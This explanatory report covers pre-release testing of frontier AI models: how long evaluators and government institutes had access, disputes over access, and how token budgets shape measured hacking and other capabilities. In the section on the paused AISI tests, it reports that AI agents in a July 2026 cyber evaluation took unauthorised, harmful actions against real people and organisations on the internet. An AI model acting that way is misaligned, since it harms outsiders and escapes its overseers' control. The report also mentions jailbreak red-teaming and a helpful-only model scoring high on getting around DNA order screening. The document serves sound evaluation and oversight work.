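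Apollo Research has published too few testing periods to show a trend, but those it has published are short. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a paper by Stein and colleagues that miclchen cites. Anthropic described outside testing of that model as a "very rapid turnaround" on "fairly short notice". With Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday, February 5. Even with access until the launch, Apollo would have had only eight weekdays to test the second checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that the actual window was shorter, and it gave no formal assessment of the model.

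SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and there is no figure from an earlier or later model to compare that with. Its access also ended unusually long before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, two weeks after SecureBio's last day. OpenAI needed some of that time to read the findings and decide how to respond, and it may also have been finishing the model, but the launch date alone does not explain why SecureBio's access was so short.

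### Have developers and evaluators become more open?

Disclosure has varied between reports without a steady trend. In November 2025, METR published a log of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation with eight dated entries. Its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but gives no dates, and METR does not explain why. OpenAI reviewed both before publication, though METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, not an approval of its conclusions.

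The same report gives more detail about which model METR tested. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, OpenAI's name for a helpful-only model. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gave exact dates, but the model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them. SecureBio's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol mentions only an "assessment period", but this time its experts had a railfree version. That version set a new high score on a task about getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The safeguarded launch candidate refused the same task outright. When evaluators are trying to measure dangerous knowledge, access to a helpful-only version can help them more than an extra week with one that refuses.

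Anthropic, by contrast, has started reporting durations. Its accounts of METR's work on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 give no duration. It first reported the ten business days for Mythos 5.1, and then for Opus 5.5. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and published the system card on April 7. If outside evaluators did not get the model before employees did, they had at most about six weeks, and perhaps far less.

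### The selection problem

All these durations are known because somebody chose to publish them. miclchen included only models with a specific or approximate published duration, and warns that they may not represent the industry because many other models had outside tests of unknown length.

Almost every entry concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, so the gaps are far from random. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports. It produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 cover OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR says that xAI has also given it access and tokens, but the list has no report on an xAI model. Google's only entry with a duration is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, and the duration is given only as "a number of weeks".

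METR's list ends with Opus 5.5 and does not include GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, though METR or others may have tested them. METR did test Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but the list omits them because METR's findings appeared in Anthropic's system cards.

The published average could be too low or too high, depending on who discloses the testing time. Evaluators who had too little time have a reason to mention it, since it helps to explain thin results, while developers that allowed plenty of time have a reason to advertise it. Suppose ten evaluators each test a model, five for one week and five for four weeks, so that the true average is 2.5 weeks. If four of the evaluators who had one week publish their figure and two of the others do, the published average is two weeks. If two of those who had one week and four of the others publish, it is three weeks.

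Selective reporting can also create a false trend. METR's windows with OpenAI went from six days to three weeks, then two weeks, and the next figure, for GPT-5.6 Sol, is missing. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether it was closer to four weeks, which would suggest steady growth with one dip, or to five days, which would suggest a return to 2024 levels.

The published figures exclude evaluators who asked for early access and did not get it. If ten more evaluators in the example had asked and been refused, the average for all twenty would be 1.25 weeks. The figures therefore cover only a few well-connected evaluators and the two developers that disclose the most. An average outside group has probably had less time before an average launch, often none.

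## How long have government institutes had before launches?

Government testers have had less time than METR in the few cases with a published figure. The UK's AISI had about a week with each of two Anthropic models in late 2025 and three working days with a third in early 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had a week with each of the last two of these models. Later in 2026, it was unclear whether AISI would get models before launch at all. The White House reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test first, and AISI had paused its riskiest tests after a security incident.

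### The joint tests of late 2024

The US and UK institutes began by testing models together. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025. In the autumn of 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests of biology, hacking and software development. They published a joint report on Claude four weeks after its launch and one on o1 about two weeks after its launch.

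The institutes called their findings preliminary and wrote that they had limited time and resources. miclchen's list of published durations includes neither test, so there is no early figure for judging whether government institutes now get less time.

### About a week, then three working days

The durations that do exist come mostly from Anthropic's system cards, as quoted by miclchen.

| Model | Launch | AISI | CAISI |
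|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Access from September 22 | No figure listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 8 days, from November 13 | One week, including at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, so AISI had at most five working days to test it before launch day. These dates fit Stein and colleagues' figure of less than a week, which they also give for Apollo Research.

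The eight days of testing for Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days. If so, testing ran from Thursday, November 13, to Thursday, November 20, which included six working days, and only one full working day remained before the launch. Eight working days would have ended on launch day, too late for Anthropic to do much about the results.

AISI then had three working days with Opus 4.6, half as many as before. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a trend, and the quoted passages don't explain the drop. Still, three days is much less than AISI's first-year estimate of one to two weeks for even its lightest tests, including quality assurance and reporting. But AISI may have automated much of this work by 2026, and it could do some of the quality assurance and reporting after its access ended.

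Safeguard tests are harder to compress into a few days than automated tests. AISI's specialists try to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to answer harmful requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request.

If the easier model took a specialist one hour, the harder one would take 40 hours, or a working week. A specialist with three working days would run out of time and could report only that they had found no jailbreak. Several specialists could share the work only if they could try separate approaches without waiting for one another's results. As safeguards improve, finding no jailbreak in the same number of days is therefore weaker evidence that nobody can get past them.

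Unusually, the figure for CAISI's red-teaming of Opus 4.5 gives some idea of how a government tester used its window. Red-teaming took up about half or more of the week's five working days. The passage doesn't account for the rest, which may have gone to setting up access, automated tests or writing.

The entries for OpenAI and Google models on miclchen's list give no durations for either institute. The three figures in the table cover only a small part of AISI's work. It had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, though some were open-source models for which it needed no early access.

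### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI published its own results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, but *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives no dates for AISI's access or tests. The announcement date is also a less useful reference point than usual because Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of partners. AISI could have kept testing after April 7 and still have finished before any general release.

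AISI's results give some idea of how much testing it managed to do. It ran Mythos Preview ten times through a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack three times, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps per run.

A second exercise was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. It was less conclusive because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first, so AISI could not tell how good the model was at attacking the equipment itself. AISI could find out by starting the model beyond that point, but an engineer would have to rebuild the exercise and run it again, and a team with only a few days of access may not have time. AISI did not cite a lack of time as the reason for the inconclusive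 result.

For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month, the only duration miclchen lists is SecureBio's eight days.

### The American government takes a larger role

The Trump administration had dropped AI security reviews it considered too burdensome, but according to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. In 2026, CAISI took on new voluntary evaluations, and the administration considered making government reviews of all new models mandatory. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. By early August, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

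Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was also choosing which companies and other organisations could have access to the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since a government can influence who gets a model early without approving its general release.

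There were also reports in June 2026 of restrictions on CAISI's public reports. If CAISI publishes less, outsiders will depend more on developers even for basic facts such as how long CAISI had a model. The one-week figures for CAISI's access to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both already come from Anthropic.

CAISI may also have a new name. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, calls the American partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

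### American agencies first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI, the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). METR, which is American, had access to the same model for ten business days.

AISI could not fully make up for this by testing the public version after the launch. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block some high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, which are among the tasks AISI most needs to test. An evaluator with access only to Fable would learn much more about the safeguards than about what the model could do without them.

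On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries received the models. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI.

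A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models. The policy may have been recent, or American agencies may have previously finished early enough for AISI to also test before the launch. The published durations for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 don't show which institute tested first.

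Testing in sequence can shorten the second institute's window even if nobody means to exclude it. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing ten business days before its launch. If both institutes start at once, each has ten days. If CAISI goes first and takes six days, AISI has four. If CAISI finds a problem and needs another week, AISI has none. The developer could postpone the launch to give AISI more time, but no British law requires it to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

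The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI's difficulties began earlier, since Mythos 5.1 came out 40 days before the reported reversal. Nobody has published when either company first held a model back or when AISI next received one.

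### What officials and companies have confirmed

The strongest evidence is for AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The evidence that the White House asked for this is weaker. Stan reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, and the American official who defended the policy spoke to Politico anonymously. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet got a reply from the White House. Anthropic's statement shows that it was consulting the government about access, but doesn't mention a request to test first.

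The reported reversal had even less evidence behind it at the time. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, attributes the news to the Telegraph alone. Representatives for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. That makes the reversal more believable but doesn't show what the White House told the companies.

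### AISI pauses its riskiest tests

By AISI's own account, AI agents took unauthorised, harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet during a cyber test in July 2026. AISI detected the problem on July 28 and disclosed it a week later in its *Incident Report*. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it improved security. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work that week.

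The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the dispute over access. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models all came out during the pause. Even with early access, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on them before launch, but it could have tested them for biological risks or weak safeguards. The lack of access therefore prevented more testing than the pause alone would have.

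The American request apparently stayed in force for about ten days after AISI resumed most of its work. So for almost ten weeks, from early August to October 11, at least one of the two obstacles stood in the way of a full AISI cyber test of any new OpenAI or Anthropic model before its launch.

Before restarting its riskiest tests, AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. This left those staff less time to test models.

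The new controls may also affect later tests. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. An agent with restricted access may fail at tasks it could do with full access, so the results of a safer test may understate what an attacker could achieve. Live monitoring could also slow testing if it needs people, because evaluators often save time by leaving long runs to finish overnight. AISI may be able to automate most of the monitoring.

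### The autumn models

AISI went back to testing the strongest American models that autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The article, published on December 2, does not establish how long AISI had either model or whether testing began before launch. Testing after launch could produce the same result, but it would be too late to influence OpenAI's decision to release the model.

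The timing is slightly clearer for Mythos 5.2, since AISI had a version of it before the launch. If that version arrived only after the reported reversal on October 11, AISI had at most seven weeks and probably less. It may have had only a few days, as with Opus 4.6.

Models have now beaten AISI's hardest network, so AISI has to build a harder one before it can find the limits of the next model. When it reported on Mythos Preview, it was already planning networks with active defenders and security software, because its existing ones lacked both and were becoming too easy. Engineers can build these between launches, when AISI has no new model to test.

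### Staff, money and secret knowledge

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. According to Stan, Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, which would mean CAISI has less money. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. These are useful for its own research and for testing models that anyone can download, but less useful for testing an unreleased Claude or GPT model, which runs on the developer's machines under the developer's usage limits.

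A large staff can partly compensate for a short window. If AISI assigned 20 people to a model for three working days, they could put in 60 person-days of work, as much as a team of six could do in two weeks. But all 20 would have to be ready when the model arrived, and much of their work would have to be done in parallel. AISI has little slack for that, because it has tested more than 30 systems in about two years, or more than one a month, and the same people also do research and build new tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to take on other work besides pre-release testing, warn against overstretching its technical staff.

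AISI can do some of the slowest work before it gets a model. To test laboratory skills, it asks models to write instructions for biology experiments and scores the instructions on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential and would not work. AISI checked the scale by having people carry out some of the instructions in a laboratory. Another AI model now does the scoring, so AISI can assess a new model without repeating the laboratory work.

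Studies with human participants are harder to prepare in advance, because AISI would need to run a new one to learn whether a new model helps people more than the last model did. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95 percent level).

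Governments have some knowledge that most private evaluators can't get. AISI employs people from Britain's national security community and works with the NCSC. In November 2024, the US institute set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to test AI models for national security risks. A specialist with access to classified information about weapons may know which step people who try to build one usually fail at. The specialist can then ask the model about that step first and recognise a correct answer that an outside biologist or physicist might miss. Starting there could save much of the time in a three-day testing window.

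AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outside researchers cannot examine those tasks for faults or repeat the tests. When a government institute reports that a model failed, readers have to trust that the test was sound and that the institute put enough effort into it. Publishing how long the testing took would help them judge the effort without revealing any secrets.

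## How much compute did testers use, and what did larger budgets reveal?

The outside evaluators that publish their limits have allowed models between 2.5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt at a task. The limit can greatly change results on hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. But on medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual made almost no difference.

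### Published limits

AISI sets its lowest token limit when it compares models over time. For the trend estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task. It chose a low limit because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. It acknowledges that the limit and its simple harness both understate what models can do.

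AISI allows more tokens when it wants to know how far a model can get. In its test of Mythos Preview, it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens for the easier hacking exercises but allowed 50 million for the harder ones, with five attempts at each. On the simulated corporate network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had only 10 million per attempt on the same network, so these results don't show how far they would have got with 100 million.

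Irregular limits turns instead of tokens. In each turn, the model takes an action and receives the result. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per attempt in its joint study with AISI, which AISI published in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. METR's limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 32 million tokens. METR also mentions a time limit per run in its general account of its evaluations, but doesn't give the figure.

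These token limits are hard to compare because testers usually count everything a model reads and writes, and a model rereads its earlier work at every step. With 100,000 tokens of history, a model would use 50 million tokens in 500 steps, even if it wrote only a line or two each time. A harness that sends the history more often gets fewer steps from the same budget. METR's harness had this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR warns that directly comparing models' token use can be misleading.

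Many evaluations have no published limit on tokens, time or cost. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources, including system cards, research papers and leaderboards. They found no token limit in 69 percent of them, no time limit in 77 percent and no cost limit in 93 percent. AISI's web posts about its 2024 tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the sources without a token limit. If a model did badly in one of these evaluations, readers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

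| Tester | Test | Limit per attempt | Published cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Trend estimates for hacking | 2.5 million tokens | – |
| AISI | Scaling study on hacking tasks | 50 million tokens | $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| AISI | Simulated corporate network | 100 million tokens | About $80 |
| Irregular | Scaling study on hacking tasks | 1,000 turns | From under $1 to nearly $100 |
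| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks | 32 million tokens | – |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Public benchmarks in four other fields | 5 to 30 million tokens | – |

The $80 for the simulated network comes from McFadyen and colleagues' survey.

### What a test costs, and who supplies the tokens

At AISI's average of $10 a run, a suite of 78 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800. If every run cost the maximum of $60, the total would be $46,800. Either sum is small for an institute with £66 million a year. It would be a larger share of the budget for a nonprofit that tests several models a month, but still much less than the salaries of the engineers who run the test.

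But costs rise quickly with the budget. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, published in August 2026, some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. One model used up to a billion on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI's most expensive runs cost roughly a dollar per million tokens. At that price, a billion-token attempt would cost about $1,000, and 780 such attempts would cost about $780,000.

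Evaluators don't always pay these prices, because developers often supply the tokens. There is no figure for how many they supply. METR lists the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI made available through its API, but doesn't give the number of tokens or the rate limit (the cap on how many tokens a tester can use per minute). METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't give these figures either. AISI priced its runs in dollars but didn't say whether it paid for them.

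A rate limit can restrict testing more than cost does. If all 780 attempts in the example used their full 50 million tokens, they would use 39 billion. At a hypothetical limit of one million tokens per minute, that would take 27 days, longer than almost any access window with a published length. The average run costs about a sixth of the maximum, so the real total might be closer to 6.5 billion tokens, but even that would take four and a half days, compared with the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

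Long attempts are slow even without rate limits. If each turn takes half a minute, an attempt of 1,000 turns lasts more than eight hours.

### The AISI and Irregular study

Evaluators used to have good reason to keep budgets small, because older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. A larger budget mostly raised the cost. To test whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on frontier models released before and during November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns. To let the models work that long, AISI used a compaction tool, which shortens the record of earlier work to make room for more. Irregular did something similar.

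Every model did better with more compute, and the newer ones gained the most. AISI concluded that recent models benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as tasks the models couldn't do.

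The study covered only hacking, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness. But models tested on the same type of harness still differed in how much they gained. AISI considered its samples large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to measure success rates precisely.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference between older and newer models. During training, a model uses at most a certain amount of compute on each task. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 apparently gained nothing from using more than that when tested. If such a model had trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, a million would not help it. Some newer models keep improving well past their training maximum, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders seldom know this maximum,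 so they can't use it to predict where a model will stop improving and have to run the long test instead.

### Equal gains for each doubling

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As a formula, the success rate at a budget of *B* tokens is

S(B) = a + b log₂(B)

Here *b* is the gain per doubling, and *a* sets the height of the line. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million multiplies the budget by 25, which is about 4.6 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At 10 million tokens, after 2.3 doublings, the model would succeed about 17.5 percent of the time.

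By the same arithmetic, one more doubling, to 100 million tokens, would raise the model's success rate to about 35 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take around 660 million tokens per attempt, 13 times the budget that got it to 30 percent.

The formula can only hold over a limited range. In this example, it gives a success rate of zero at about one million tokens, a negative rate below that, and a rate above 100 percent at large enough budgets. It also describes an average over many tasks. A model may need 3 million tokens for one task and 40 million for another, and tokens beyond those amounts don't help. If the amounts needed are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional tasks, so the average success rate rises in a straight line on that scale.

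Experiments outside hacking suggest that the gains from each tenfold increase in budget eventually shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range. The tests measured performance in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger set wins ten times out of eleven. The agents' gains per tenfold increase rose to a peak and then shrank, until one long session no longer had an advantage over many separate ones. An evaluator who tested a model up to 10 million tokens and extrapolated in a straight line to a billion could therefore overestimate its performance.

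### Seven benchmarks instead of one

AISI next tested whether the result held outside hacking. It summarised the work in July 2026 in *More compute, more capability*, and a technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues describes most of the experiments. AISI ran six models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. All the models used the same simple harness, with compaction, and could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those attempts, the harness reported whether each answer was right (or, on the medical questions, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

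The researchers compared results at their own large budgets with results at the budgets others typically use. The last column below shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings from the typical budget to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
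| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the budget limit. The total gain there was small, but the budget grew by less than half, and the gain per doubling was close to that on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, the typical budget seems to be nearly enough. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

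AISI also reports that increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, which starts from budgets well above 1 million tokens.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier data on ten models attempting 71 exercises with up to 50 million tokens, and five models attempting the simulated corporate network with up to 100 million. They considered a model to have levelled off if its score at the token limit was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the ten models had levelled off on the exercises, and three of the five were still improving on the network. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, which got stuck early, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed most of the steps.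 So even 50 million tokens, 20 times AISI's limit for trend estimates, did not show the most these models could do on the exercises.

Newer models gained more from large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Tests with small budgets therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and make the two look closer than they are. Newer models often used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve, but not on every benchmark. Although they did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite.

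### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes a model more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across all models, so that unproductive steps would not inflate the figure. The tokens needed grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

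A fixed token budget therefore cuts off long tasks but not short ones. AISI estimates that the simulated corporate network would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert work. If every task needed tokens at that rate, a limit of 2.5 million would stop models on any task that takes an expert longer than about an hour and 40 minutes. Models would do well on short tasks and fail long ones, and an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the cause was the token limit or a lack of capability.

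AISI's suite of hacking exercises has six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The model solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

The same result shows that the rule is loose. GPT-5.5 needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for five of the six tasks of at least eight hours, far fewer than the rate on the corporate network would suggest, and Mythos Preview solved all six within that limit. Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, and newer models can be more efficient. AISI's rough summary, that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, also implies that token use grows faster with task length than AISI's own exponents indicate. With an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would take 40 times as many tokens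 as an hour-long task, so it would reach billions only if the hour-long task took at least 25 million.

### What happens to the time horizon

The token limit also shortens the estimated time horizon because it prevents models from completing some long tasks. For hacking, AISI uses the horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimated an increase from about 2 hours to 14.

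The direction of the change is much better established than its size. The higher figure, 14 hours, is longer than any task in the suite, where the longest takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The lower figure also depends heavily on the statistical fit, since two models had solved nearly all of those six tasks at 2.5 million tokens. A model that fails some medium-length tasks can have a short estimated horizon even if it solves the longest ones.

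The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the lower limit, AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were also 60 percent steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the two trends cover different periods. But an institute that plans its next tests from the slower trend could find them too easy for new models by the time the tests are ready.

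### Where more compute did little

METR's check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the main evidence from a pre-deployment test that larger budgets don't always help. The model's performance improved little beyond 5 million tokens, and METR concluded that the models in its comparison were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. AISI cites METR's work as a sign that its own findings may not hold for all software tasks.

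The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent horizon of under three hours, so it seldom succeeded at the very long tasks for which tens of millions of tokens would matter. It was also older than most of the models that gained the most in AISI's tests. The November 2025 check found that 5 million tokens were nearly enough for this model, but that doesn't establish that they are enough for a model with a horizon of ten hours or more.

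METR and AISI draw these curves by working out the scores for smaller budgets from runs that had a large one, but a model might work differently if it knew from the start that it had less. METR (2026) notes this in a comparison of ways to measure ability and says the size of the effect is unclear. In METR's own curves, some models' scores jump just before the limit because the harness reminds them to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens. With a limit of 5 million tokens, the reminder would have come much earlier, and some runs that METR counted as unfinished at that point might have succeeded. The gain from a larger budget may then be even smaller than METR's curve suggests.

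*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found firmer limits. It reports that ten leading models stopped improving at some point as their runs got longer. Giving the models several separate attempts at a task helped less than it could have, because they often produced a right answer but couldn't identify it. The study deliberately excluded methods that compress the model's history, known as compaction. AISI used compaction in all its scaling studies, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a budget of 50 million tokens is only useful with a harness that can manage a long history.

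Comparisons between different models are poor evidence of whether larger budgets raise scores. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing circuit layouts, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of defensive security work, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. A better model can score higher with fewer tokens, but neither comparison shows how the same model would have scored with a different budget.

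### Why fields differ

The best explanation so far is that extra compute helps when a model can check its own work. A model trying to break into a computer can run its code, read the error and try something else until it gets in or runs out of tokens, whereas a model giving medical advice gets no feedback on whether the advice was right.

In the HealthBench attempts without feedback, no run used up its token budget. The researchers' software stopped every run after the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, so raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million would have changed nothing. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens while the model was still working.

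On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit answers raised the models' scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Evaluators need to decide which condition is closer to the danger they are testing for. An attacker can see from the computer's response whether an attempt worked, but a novice in a laboratory has nobody to point out a mistake in the protocol.

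Even on HealthBench, compute helped when the researchers split it across separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and splitting the budget was worse than a single long attempt until the total reached about 9 million tokens. The newest models generally gained the least from separate attempts. The benefit on HealthBench depends on somebody recognising the best of ten answers, which a person who needs medical advice usually can't do.

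McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve may have other causes. The questions may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, the AI grader may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the harness may have been a poor fit for the task. They used one simple harness throughout and regard their results as a conservative lower bound.

None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Giving written advice on laboratory work resembles HealthBench because the model gets no quick feedback, which suggests that small budgets might be enough. Designing a protein with specialised software is closer to programming, because the model can run the software, look at the result and try again. SecureBio's pre-release tests include both kinds of task, so a single token limit could be more than enough for written advice but too low for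 protein design.

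## How much does engineering effort change the result?

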